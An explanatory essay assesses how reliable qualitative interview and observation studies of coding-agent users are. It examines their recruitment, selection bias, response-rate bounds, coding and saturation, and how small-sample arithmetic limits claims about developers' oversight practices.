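# How far interview and observation studies of coding agent users can be trusted

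## What qualitative studies of coding agent users do

A coding agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans, edits files and runs commands in a codebase (a software project's source code) to reach a goal set by a person. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot. Earlier AI tools for programmers completed a line of code or answered a question in a chat window, and the programmer did the rest. An agent can take a bug report, search the files for the cause, change several of them, run the tests and use the error messages to try again, without further input from the user.

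Oversight is what a person does to direct, check, stop or correct an agent, before, during or after its run. Before the run, the user can read the agent's plan and amend it. During the run, the agent may ask permission to execute a command or change a file, and the user can watch the tool's trace of files read, commands executed and edits made. Afterwards, the user can test the finished code or read it as a "diff", a display of the lines that have changed.

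Users can switch much of this off. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes an "auto mode" in which the agent works without routine permission prompts while a classifier blocks irreversible or destructive actions. Settings that let an agent act without asking the user to confirm each action are generally called auto-approve. So knowing which product a developer uses is not enough to know which checks they carry out.

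The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that such rules assume oversight is feasible without specifying what it looks like in practice. They add that most earlier research on oversight was either conceptual or confined to controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks.

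Usage logs automatically record prompts, approvals, interruptions and edits. A log can show that a developer accepted a change four seconds after it appeared, but not why. She may have followed the agent line by line as it wrote, or she may have decided that morning to leave everything to the tests. To learn people's reasons, researchers use qualitative studies, which interpret interviews, observations or open-ended answers to find out how and why people act. Interviews provide self-report, a person's own account of what they do, did or achieved. In a think-aloud observation, a participant works on a task and says what they are thinking while researchers watch.

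### Four studies

Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on interviews alone, asking 17 experienced developers what overseeing an agent meant to them without offering a definition. They identified four forms of oversight in the answers: a priori control (setting limits before handing over a task), co-planning with the agent, real-time monitoring, and post hoc review of the result. They also described four shortcuts that developers take in review. Some treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, or skim the output for anything odd. When the material is unfamiliar, they tend simply to trust the agent.

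The other three research teams watched people work. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) gave 19 Microsoft developers the Cursor agent and asked them to resolve open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in projects they had already contributed code to. Most had never used Cursor, so each session began with a tutorial. The researchers told the developers to try the agent for everything and make only small changes by hand. The developers attempted 33 issues. They dropped four for outside reasons and were satisfied with the fix in 16 of the other 29.

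For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) ran sessions with 13 developers, who brought their own tasks and usual tools. The researchers also ran a survey with open-ended questions and analysed 99 responses. "Vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, in which a person trusts the agent's output without carefully reviewing the code.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers at work for 40 minutes, then immediately had them draw diagrams of how they supervise agents. The researchers started from Sheridan's older five-stage theory of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Their version for coding agents has seven stages. One of the added stages is "wait", in which the agent runs while the developer turns to another task or, as one participant said, to YouTube.

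| Study | Method | Participants | Session length | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Observation with interview; separate survey | 13 observed; 99 survey answers | 45 minutes of observation, 30 of interview; survey of about 15 minutes | Experienced developers plan and supervise the agent's work and do not "vibe" |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Interviews | 17 | About 60 minutes | Four forms of oversight, four shortcuts in review |
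| Park and colleagues | Interview, think-aloud observation, diagram drawing | 19 | About 90 minutes (10, 40 and 30 for the three parts) | Seven stages of supervision: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, update assets |
| Kumar and colleagues | Think-aloud observation with questionnaires | 19, on 33 issues | About 60 minutes | About half the issues resolved; step-by-step work succeeded more often than handing over the whole issue at once |

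### How a phrase becomes a category

An hour of interview produces many pages of transcript. To get from 17 such transcripts to four forms of oversight, researchers code them, which here means attaching short labels to passages of text and then grouping the labels. Dhanorkar and colleagues give enough detail to follow one label through the whole process.

On the first pass through the transcripts, Dhanorkar gave actions, practices and difficulties labels in the participants' own words, a step researchers call open coding. One label was "set deny lists". A deny list names actions that an agent may not take. In Claude Code, for instance, the program that runs the model enforces these rules whatever the model attempts, according to Anthropic's documentation. The quotation closest to this label in the published findings comes from P03, an engineering manager, who spoke of updating "the deny list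 where I don't want the agent to ever delete something".

On the second pass she looked for what the labels had in common and arrived at 13 broader ones, known as axial codes. One of these was "a priori control". Dhanorkar and Passi at first disagreed about whether to keep it separate from "co-planning" or merge the two under "control". They went back to the transcripts and kept the codes separate because they differed in function. A developer who writes a deny list sets a limit in advance, whereas a developer who argues with the agent over a draft plan is steering it. On the last pass the two researchers grouped their codes under two headings, the forms of oversight work and the shortcuts that developers use to get round its difficulties. The paper presents a priori control as the earliest of the four forms and defines it as any instructions that a developer gives an agent before the task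 to steer its work and set bounds on it.

P03 was talking about a setting that stops deletions, but the category also includes files of standing instructions, bans on particular code libraries and background information about the project. Grouping these together is sensible for some purposes, since all of it happens before the task begins. For safety, though, the grouping combines two different kinds of control. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules block an action in every permission mode, while written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. A finding that developers "exercise a priori control" therefore doesn't show whether they blocked an action or only gave the model instructions.

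The researchers' questions also affect the categories they report. The interview guide covered what developers do before, during and after the agent runs, and the published forms of oversight follow roughly that order. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the structure a useful organising device, not an exact representation, though they also note that participants separated co-planning from monitoring without prompting. If the disagreement over "control" had gone the other way, the literature would have three forms of oversight instead of four, with no difference in how developers behaved. Nor do the four forms conflict with the seven stages of Park and colleagues, because neither number is a measurement and each reflects how finely the team chose to divide its material.

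The categories are still not arbitrary, and researchers check one another's coding. Usually they discuss it until they agree, as Dhanorkar's team and Huang's did. Park and colleagues built a first version of their framework from eight sessions, then compared it with each of the following 11, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop. Kumar and colleagues had a second person recode a session without seeing the original labels. They then computed Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between coders that corrects for chance and reaches 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.92 for the labels of developers' actions and 0.89 for the labels of their exchanges with the agent. Figures that high mean that two people can apply the same labels consistently, at least for the one session they both coded. No statistic can settle whether a different set of labels would have been more useful.

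### Existence, prevalence and effectiveness

The finding about deny lists could support an existence claim, that some developers restrict an agent in advance. A reader might also cite it for a prevalence claim, that most developers do this or that they do it for most tasks, or for an effectiveness claim, that restricting agents in advance prevents damage. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to confuse them.

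One well-documented case is enough to show that a practice exists, provided the account is true. P03 says that he keeps a deny list, so at least one engineering manager works this way. Qualitative studies usually also record the circumstances and the reasons. Nine of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues watched reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working within their own field. Three others were working outside theirs and did not necessarily read the code, though they were sceptical of the agent's decisions and checked how the program behaved. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent for explanations. The pattern suggests that a person might read everything one day and much less the next because the second task is outside their field. This is a good hypothesis, and a questionnaire with fixed answers would probably have missed it.

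These studies are less informative about how common a behavior is. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees mostly did not look at the agent's reasoning as it worked, while Kumar and colleagues saw their participants follow the agent live after 84% of prompts. Both findings may well be right, but neither measures how often developers in general watch their agents. The interviewees mostly gave their agents small jobs, which one of them said took a few dozen seconds to a minute, and a quick look at the result was often enough. The developers in the observation sessions were mostly new to the tool and had a researcher in the meeting with them.

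That calls for counting many more people or sessions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 203 agent users. Most said that agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Logs allow larger counts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions. It also cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version. Samples this large make it reasonable to ask how common something is, although the people in them may not resemble developers in general.

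An effectiveness claim requires comparing what happens with a practice to what would have happened without it. The closest any of these four studies comes is Kumar and colleagues' comparison of two ways of delegating. Developers who divided an issue into steps and gave the agent one at a time succeeded on 83% of their issues, while those who handed over the whole description at once succeeded on 38%. But the developers picked their own strategy, and those who went step by step also read the existing code themselves on 15 of 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for the rest. The reading, or whatever made them inclined to read, could explain the difference. One participant said that he handed over whole issues when they were self-contained, which if anything should have favoured that strategy. Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as a success if the developer was satisfied with the fix. They ran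 no statistical tests on these results and warn against generalising from them.

Choosing how to measure successful oversight is hard. In *Beyond the Prompt*, a study of ten developers by Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), one participant's code passed most of the tests, but the participant could not explain the solution. Whether oversight worked in that case depends on whether the aim was working code or a person who understands it. Interviews are even less able to settle whether oversight worked, because a developer who treats passing tests as proof of correctness can explain why, but cannot report errors that both she and the tests missed.

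Software engineering researchers widely accept that methods suit some questions better than others. *Selecting Empirical Methods for Software Engineering Research*, by Easterbrook, Singer and colleagues, reviews the available methods and the types of question each best addresses. Interviews and close observation are designed to establish that a practice exists, how people carry it out and what they think they are doing. Researchers who use them to study coding agent users mostly stay within these limits. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not set out to quantify how developers use agents, Park and colleagues leave evidence on effectiveness to future work, and Huang and colleagues want further studies to check whether the practices they saw speed up development.

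Their summaries are sometimes bolder. "Professional developers do not vibe code", read literally, is a claim about an entire profession. Dhanorkar and colleagues write that the ideal of continuous human control over agents "often prove[s] unscalable", a claim about both frequency and effectiveness that rests on 17 conversations. People quote sentences like these when they argue about how well human oversight works and whether it will keep working as agents take on more. What can a study of a dozen or two developers add to that argument?

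## How participants are recruited, and who is missing

How far a study can be trusted depends first on who its dozen or two participants were and how the researchers found them. A paper's recruitment section, usually a few paragraphs at the start of the methods, is best read as a series of filters: where the researchers looked for people, whom they accepted, how many of those they approached replied, and whom they dropped afterwards. Each filter excludes some people, and the reader has to judge whether those people would have given different answers.

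Most researchers who study coding agent users rely on purposive sampling, which means they choose participants who have the experience under study instead of sampling at random. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when participants differ from the people a claim is about. Whether a sample is biased therefore depends on the claim. For example, a study of thirteen enthusiasts is good evidence of how enthusiasts work but poor evidence of how the profession as a whole works.

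### Two recruitment sections, filter by filter

For one of their two samples, Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers. They found 12 through their own networks and the last by snowball sampling, which means asking participants to suggest others. Each needed at least three years of professional experience, some practice with agents, and a realistic task to work on in front of the researchers. The last condition probably excluded the most people, since many employers would not let an outsider watch work on their code. Five of the 13 worked on production software, three on exploratory research, and five on open-source or personal projects. Huang and colleagues say professionals don't "vibe" partly because they work on production software with real stakeholders, but most of the developers they observed were working on other kinds of projects.

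For the survey, the researchers collected the addresses of GitHub users who in the past year had contributed to, reported a problem with, bookmarked or copied any of several dozen code repositories. Most of these repositories were related to AI, including those of Cursor and Claude Code, though a few were general data libraries. Of the 4,141 people found this way, 249 (6%) answered. Only 104 of the 249 were adults with three years of professional experience who had used at least one agent. The researchers then discarded five answers they suspected an AI had written, leaving 99.

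Huang and colleagues say their survey has "a deliberate selection bias towards people positive towards AI". They consider this desirable for learning about strategies and which tasks suit agents, but less appropriate for learning how developers feel about agents. They are right about strategies, because someone who has barely used an agent has none to describe. Their view is more doubtful for task suitability, because respondents rated agents on the task they had just done, giving an average of 4.7 out of 6, and people who like a tool are likely to rate it generously.

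Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted power users, meaning early adopters and heavy users in well-resourced organisations. They started with professional contacts and asked them for more names. They then used a screening questionnaire to admit only developers who called themselves at least "somewhat experienced" with agents and used them for work at least weekly. They dropped one more person after the interview's opening questions cast doubt on that person's understanding or use of agents.

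Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Dhanorkar and colleagues had not planned this. Developers elsewhere hesitated to take part because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, their work was proprietary and makers of agents compete with each other, whereas Microsoft colleagues felt freer to share details. The 12 came from separate teams with no common projects, and the five outsiders described similar experiences. This shows that these experiences occur outside Microsoft, but five people are too few to show that Microsoft's developers are typical. Fifteen of the 17 listed GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, among their agents, and 15 lived in the United States. Kumar and colleagues also studied Microsoft developers from inside the company. In the version of their study titled *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), they acknowledge that the company's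 active promotion of AI probably influenced the participants and may have influenced the researchers.

| Filter | Huang and colleagues, observation | Huang and colleagues, survey | Dhanorkar and colleagues, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Own networks (12), referral (1) | Users active around mostly AI-related GitHub repositories | Professional contacts, then referrals |
| Whom they accepted | 3+ years' experience, had used agents, could show a task | 3+ years' experience, had used an agent | At least "somewhat experienced" with agents, weekly use at work |
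| Who replied | Not reported | 249 of 4,141 | Not reported |
| Whom they dropped | None reported | 145 ineligible, 5 suspected AI answers | 1 after further screening |
| Final sample | 13 | 99 | 17 |

### What a 6% response rate leaves open

In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned that they decide the architecture and design themselves when they work with agents. It is tempting to conclude that about half of the people contacted do so. To see how much of that conclusion comes from the data, take round figures: 6% answered, and half of those reported the practice. So 3% of everyone contacted reported it, 3% answered without reporting it, and the remaining 94% are unknown. If none of the 94% follow the practice, the overall share is 3%. If all of them do, it is 97%. Writing *r* for the response rate, *p* for the share among respondents and *q* for the unknown share among everyone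 else,

overall share = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

Because *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is always 1 − *r* wide, which here is 94 percentage points. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits worst-case bounds and describes them as free of assumptions and as the widest range consistent with the data.

The data alone rule out only shares below 3% or above 97%, and they give no reason to favor the midpoint or any other value between those bounds. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who did not answer. If between 30% and 70% of them follow the practice, the overall share is between 31% and 69%, though others can dispute the 30 and the 70. Anyone who quotes the survey as showing that "half of developers" follow the practice has assumed that *q* equals *p*, meaning that those who ignored the email follow it at the same rate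 as those who replied.

Inviting more people would not narrow the bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. If Huang and colleagues had written to 41,410 people and 6% had answered, they would have had ten times as many answers and the same bounds. Manski argues that researchers should report wide ranges because strong assumptions invite dispute, while conclusions that rest on weak ones can win broad agreement. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran applied worst-case bounds to surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so conservative. That is a fair practical objection, since a range from 3% to 97% cannot guide a decision. But if 90% of people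 answered, the same method would give a range only ten points wide.

A low response rate, such as 6%, biases a survey only if the decision to answer is related to how a person supervises agents. It may be, because people with strong views about AI may be more likely to open an email about it and spend 15 minutes on the questions. A 6% response rate is not unusually low. For *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026), researchers sent 3,000 invitations to developers on a research panel run by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They got 165 clicks and 56 completed surveys, a response rate below 2%.

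The bounds also cover only the people contacted, so even a 100% response rate would not bring in developers whom the recruitment method missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how maintainers handle AI-written contributions, also recruited through repositories. It lists private repositories, smaller projects, regulated organisations and teams that do not use GitHub as likely to be underrepresented.

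### A trial that lost its keenest users

Researchers can rarely tell how people who did not take part would have changed a result. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, got closer than most when it tried to update its earlier trial, which had found that experienced open-source developers were slower with AI. The new trial began in August 2025 and collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it does not affect which tasks developers submit.

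In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A larger share of developers than before did not want to join a study that would take AI away for half their work. One who did join completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR believes that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 contributed to the reluctance to join, but it attributes most of the change to developers' higher expectations of AI. Pay and expectations changed between the same two trials, so comparing the trials cannot show how much each mattered.

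The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing from the trial. It also says that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR ran the trial and then found the results hard to interpret, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate.

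In METR's trial, selection worked against AI enthusiasts, because participants had to give up AI for half of their tasks. METR's first report, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), had already warned that heavy AI users might decline to take part, though at that point no developer had given this as a reason for declining. Interview studies of coding agents have the opposite bias, because enthusiasts are the most likely to agree to spend an hour talking about the tools.

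Participants may withhold tasks from observation studies too. Huang and colleagues let participants choose what to work on, and a developer about to be watched by researchers might well leave out a task that is likely to go badly. Such choices can bias the sample of tasks even if the sample of people is unbiased.

### Which way enthusiasm bends the findings

The likely direction of the error is fairly clear for speed but not for oversight. Enthusiasts have had more practice, so a study of them could exaggerate how well developers write instructions, divide up tasks and notice when an agent has gone wrong. They may also trust agents more, in which case the study would exaggerate how much developers delegate without checking.

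Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants show both tendencies. P02 and P16 both use agents daily and rated themselves "very experienced". P02 said he sometimes reviews an agent's code more stringently than a person's, while P16 said he just looks at the plan and does not care what the agent does in between. P17, who rated himself only "somewhat experienced", reads and approves every line. The three may have had different kinds of work in mind, so their answers do not test whether experience makes people careful. But they suggest that knowing a sample consists of heavy users is not enough to tell which way to correct its findings.

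Huang and colleagues targeted the people who like agents most, and no respondent described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. This bias toward enthusiasts strengthens the finding, because they are the people one would most expect to hand work over to an agent unread. But the survey also selected for other traits. Respondents averaged 12.8 years of professional experience and were willing to answer a page of mostly open-ended questions for a chance to win a gift card. Such people are probably more conscientious than average, and conscientious people read code. Developers who do hand work over unread may be the least likely to write paragraphs about how they supervise it.

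Another defence applies to studies of associations between people's traits and their answers. *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey of volunteers from three companies and argues that, if people's views of AI affected who took part, this would more likely have weakened the associations than inflated them, because when everyone in a sample likes AI about equally, there is little variation for anything else to correlate with. That is often true, but percentages and averages can still be biased. Self-selection can also create false associations. Suppose developers tend to volunteer only if they are either very keen on agents or very careful about checking code. Most volunteers who are not keen will then be careful, and keenness will appear to go with carelessness even if the two are unrelated among developers in general.

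### Who is missing

The most important people missing from these studies are those who tried agents and gave up. Dhanorkar and colleagues required weekly use, which excludes them by definition. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also admitted only current users. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for an interview study, starts with 66 people from an earlier survey who were willing to talk further, then removes academics and anyone who rarely or never uses AI-generated code, leaving 44. These criteria are reasonable for studying current practice, but a study of whether oversight works would miss some of the failures, such as developers who stopped using an agent because they could not control it. A literature table in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) includes a survey on earlier tools in which developers'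 main reasons for not using them were code that failed to meet requirements (54%) and difficulty controlling the output (48%).

In *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a study of a plugin for AI coding assistants at Yahoo, researchers deliberately sought out engineers who had stopped using the plugin or had never installed it, and got 27 responses. They do not know what share of non-active engineers replied. Someone who gives up on a plugin can also remain a heavy user of AI, and 85% of respondents had already been using AI assistants daily before the plugin existed.

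Reluctant users under a workplace mandate are harder to reach, because they appear in the logs as users and have little reason to volunteer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well and that Coinbase fired engineers who had not taken it up. A developer who uses an agent because her job depends on it might check everything out of distrust, or approve everything because the code was not her idea. All 13 developers in Huang and colleagues' observation sessions enjoyed working with agents, even though the paper says the sessions focused on developers who had adopted AI because of workplace requirements. Some people who are required to use a tool also like it, and those who resent it are unlikely to spend 75 minutes demonstrating it to a researcher they know.

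Junior developers are mostly absent too. Huang and colleagues required three years of experience, as did the JetBrains survey, and only two of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 participants had three years or less. One shortcut Dhanorkar and colleagues describe is trusting the agent when the material is unfamiliar. Beginners may take this shortcut more often because more is unfamiliar to them, but a sample with almost no beginners cannot show whether they do.

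Firms that watch their spending are also underrepresented. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants mostly had generous limits on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and cost hardly affected how they supervised agents. It might affect supervision at firms with tighter budgets. P07, for example, gives two agents the same prompt and feels more confident if their answers agree, a check that roughly doubles the bill. The Next Web reports that even Uber used up its AI budget in four months.

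Filling a gap in a sample can make the results harder to interpret. *From Delegation to Action Approval* first recruited mainly through LinkedIn, which mostly reached North Americans, and then used Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, to find respondents from the rest of the world. This broadened the sample, but if the two groups gave different answers, the reason might be geography, or that one group came through professional contacts while the other was answering surveys for money.

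### The case for studying power users

Purposive sampling is defensible because a random sample would often be worse for learning about a practice in depth. If a researcher has time for only 17 interviews, a random sample might use ten of them on people who have never run an agent. Researchers who say openly that they are aiming for depth are not misleading anyone. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* offers its results as a guide to comparable settings and disclaims any statistical estimate for all developers.

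Others argue that only heavy users are worth listening to. *The Center Has a Bias*, an essay by a programmer who describes himself as cautiously excited about agents, says that understanding these tools takes weeks of use, so anyone with an informed opinion will look like an adopter. He thinks some of the best criticism of coding agents comes from people who use them extensively. He also grants that enthusiasts have biases of their own, such as a need to justify the time they have spent. His argument is a good reason to prefer experienced critics to inexperienced ones, but a weaker reason to exclude people who used agents for weeks and then stopped, since they are also past first impressions.

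Dhanorkar and colleagues make a bolder claim for their sample of heavy users in well-resourced firms. They argue that these users show emerging practices early, and that the difficulties they meet are likely to be worse for everyone else. If they are right, a study of power users shows how most developers will work later.

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company that placed no limits on AI spending and in June 2025 set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.) Before they adopted AI, the early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than the rest. What they did with AI may therefore owe as much to this existing difference as to their head start. Even at this company, where conditions favoured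 adoption, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never appeared in the usage logs as adopters, though some may have used other tools or left before the logged tools arrived.

Other results favour the preview argument. Output rose further the longer each developer used AI, and the gains did not differ detectably by seniority, so latecomers and juniors may well see the same gains in output as early adopters. But pull requests measure output, and interviews with a few early adopters could easily have missed what happened to oversight. As AI use spread through the company, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, automated review came to cover more of them than human review did, and human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, so this may have done no harm. But the load on reviewers depends on how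 many of their colleagues use agents, so even the most skilled early adopters will not experience it while few others use them.

The claim that everyone else will struggle more holds for only some difficulties. If experienced developers struggle to understand code they did not write, beginners will probably struggle more. But some of the problems that power users report come from heavy use. P13 complained about the volume of code that agents produce, and somebody who uses an agent once a week has much less of it to read.

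Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they all recruit the same kind of person. Huang and colleagues expect their main findings to hold as agents improve, and note that they are consistent with *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025), which also found that developers who work with AI still rely on traditional engineering skills. But the informants in that study were all early adopters too, and according to its limitations section, the findings may not apply to developers who take up AI later.

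## From a few cases to a general finding

If Huang and colleagues had drawn 13 names at random from a list of every professional developer who uses coding agents, and all 13 had agreed to take part, there would be no selection bias. Thirteen people would still be too few to settle some questions, though enough for others, and we can work out which with simple probability.

### What a small random sample can miss

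Say a share *p* of developers follow some practice, such as running agents only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no lasting damage. The chance that a randomly chosen developer does not follow it is 1 − *p*. For *n* developers chosen independently, the chance that none of them follows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting the practice at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of developers follow a practice, a sample of 13 will include at least one of them about 75% of the time. A sample of 17, the number Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, will include one about 83% of the time. If only 5% follow the practice, a sample of 13 has about an even chance of including one of them, and it takes 59 participants to raise that chance to 95%.

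The same arithmetic applies when everyone in the sample does the same thing. If all 13 participants review their agent's plan, a sizeable minority of developers may still never do so. If 21% never did, a random sample of 13 would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share who never review the plan is 21%.

| Size of random sample | Chance of meeting a 1% practice | 5% practice | 10% practice | 30% practice | If all participants do something, share of developers who might not |
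|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12% | 49% | 75% | 99% | up to 21% |
| 17 | 16% | 58% | 83% | over 99% | up to 16% |
| 19 | 17% | 62% | 86% | over 99% | up to 15% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | up to 5% |

Small samples are therefore likely to reveal common practices, but they are weak evidence that an uncommon practice doesn't exist. Such practices can matter a great deal for oversight. If one developer in 20 lets an agent work unsupervised on a live database, those developers could cause much of the damage.

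The table also assumes that anyone who follows a practice will mention it or be seen doing it, which is optimistic for a single session of about an hour. If 10% of developers follow a practice but each has a 50% chance of revealing it, the practice is as hard to find as one that 5% follow and always reveal. The chance that at least one of 17 interviews reveals it then falls from 83% to 58%.

Percentages from samples this small are very imprecise. Nine of Huang and colleagues' 13 developers, or 69%, reviewed every change the agent made. The researchers note that this fits with METR's first trial, in which 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. But even if the 13 had been sampled at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 91% (an exact 95% confidence interval), so the result would have fitted with almost any majority in METR's trial. If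 one participant in 17 reports a practice, the corresponding range is 0.1% to 29%.

### Colleagues count for less than strangers

These calculations assume that participants are independent of one another. Twelve of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 participants work for the same company, and coworkers may answer alike because they have the same tools, training or rules. If they do, each additional coworker adds less information than an independent participant would.

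As an illustration, assume a correlation of 0.2 between the answers of any two of the 12 colleagues, and none between anyone else's. For a practice that half of developers follow, this means that two colleagues would match 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two strangers. If *n* is the whole sample, *m* the number of colleagues and *ρ* the correlation, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent participants who would give an equally precise percentage, is

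*n*² / (*n* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*) = 17² / (17 + 12 × 11 × 0.2) ≈ 6.7.

So the 17 interviews would give as much information as about seven independent ones. Giving the five outsiders more weight than the 12 colleagues would raise that figure to nearly nine at best. Clustering has less effect on the chance of finding a rare practice. If 10% of users follow a practice, the chance that at least one interviewee does falls from 83% to 68% under the beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent clustered yes-or-no answers.

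The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A correlation of 0.05 would give an effective sample of about 12, and 0.5 would give fewer than four. The true correlation probably also differs between practices. The 12 developers shared security requirements, which could make them set similar limits on agents, but they worked on separate teams and used different agents, so their habits of reading code may be only weakly correlated.

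### When to stop interviewing

Qualitative researchers usually justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new themes, rather than by probability. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for researchers building a theory, who could stop collecting data when it no longer developed the theory's categories. Other researchers later applied it to interview studies in general. As FHI 360's *Riddle me this* points out, researchers usually need to plan the number of interviews before they start, but they can only tell whether they have reached saturation during or after the analysis.

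In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) analysed 60 interviews and found that the themes had reached saturation by the twelfth. They warned that their participants were fairly alike and their research aims focused, and that broader studies of more varied people would probably need more interviews. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of health research, cites one study that needed 17 interviews and another, spread over several sites and cultures, that needed 20 to 40. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* adds that larger samples may be needed when interviews are loosely structured or when coding is inductive, meaning that researchers develop their labels from the data instead of fixing them beforehand. Most of the studies of coding agent users have both features, so 12 interviews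 are probably too few for them.

The health review also describes a more explicit rule, from Francis and colleagues. Researchers choose an initial sample in advance, say ten interviews, then continue until a set number in a row, say three, produce nothing new. The rule is easy to check and guards reasonably well against missing many topics, but poorly against missing any particular one. Suppose ten interviews have missed a topic that 10% of people would raise. There is a 73% chance that the next three will miss it too, and the researchers will stop. If the ten interviews have missed five such topics, unrelated to one another, the chance that the next three will raise none of them drops to 21%.

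Some researchers reject saturation altogether. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists whose method of thematic analysis Huang's team followed, argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said. A fresh reading can always produce another theme, so deciding when to stop is a judgment, though the word "saturation" makes it sound like a discovery. This seems right about themes but not about practices. "A priori control" is a category that two researchers decided to keep separate from another, and there is no fixed number of such categories to find. But an engineering manager either keeps a deny list or does not, however researchers interpret the transcript, so it makes sense to ask how likely 17 interviews are to include someone who keeps one.

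Malterud, Siersma and Guassora propose a different standard in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016). They think the term "saturation" is applied inconsistently and prefer "information power", meaning that the more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants a study needs. Information power depends on the study's aim, how specific the sample is to that aim, the use of established theory, the quality of the dialogue and the analysis strategy. By these criteria, Park and colleagues' 19 participants provide fairly high information power, since all of them used agents regularly and the researchers used Sheridan's theory of supervision as a starting structure. Dhanorkar's team had a broader aim, to learn what oversight developers do, what makes it difficult and how they cope, so its 17 interviews provide less information on each question. The criteria are sensible,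 but they do not specify a required sample size, and two reviewers could apply them to the same study and disagree.

Park and colleagues give an unusually clear account of when they stopped. They built the framework from eight sessions, checked it against 11 more, and stopped when later sessions produced no new stages or loops. They removed one stage and added one loop during the checking, which shows that eight sessions had been too few and that the check could change the framework. But "later sessions" could mean two sessions or nine. If a tenth of developers had a further stage in their supervision, even a random sample of 19 sessions would miss it 14% of the time, and a few final sessions would be unlikely to reveal it.

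The framework also saturates early because its categories are broad. Almost anyone who delegates a task must plan it somehow and look at the result, so "plan" and "review" are likely to appear in the first session and every one after it. Agreement at that level is weak evidence that the researchers have seen most of the ways developers plan or review.

Next, Park and colleagues applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments. This is much more material, but it cannot show that the seven stages are complete. An AI model searched the posts and comments for passages that matched any of the seven, and the researchers kept the threads with the most matches, so a thread about an eighth kind of supervision was unlikely to be selected. The researchers accurately describe this as an application of the framework, not a test of it.

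### How questions shape answers

People tend to accept a question's assumptions when they answer it. Third Bit's *Qualitative Methods*, a teaching text on software research, gives the example of asking developers how much time AI tools save them "given that" the tools can write routine code. A developer who is slowed down by the tools has to contradict the interviewer to say so.

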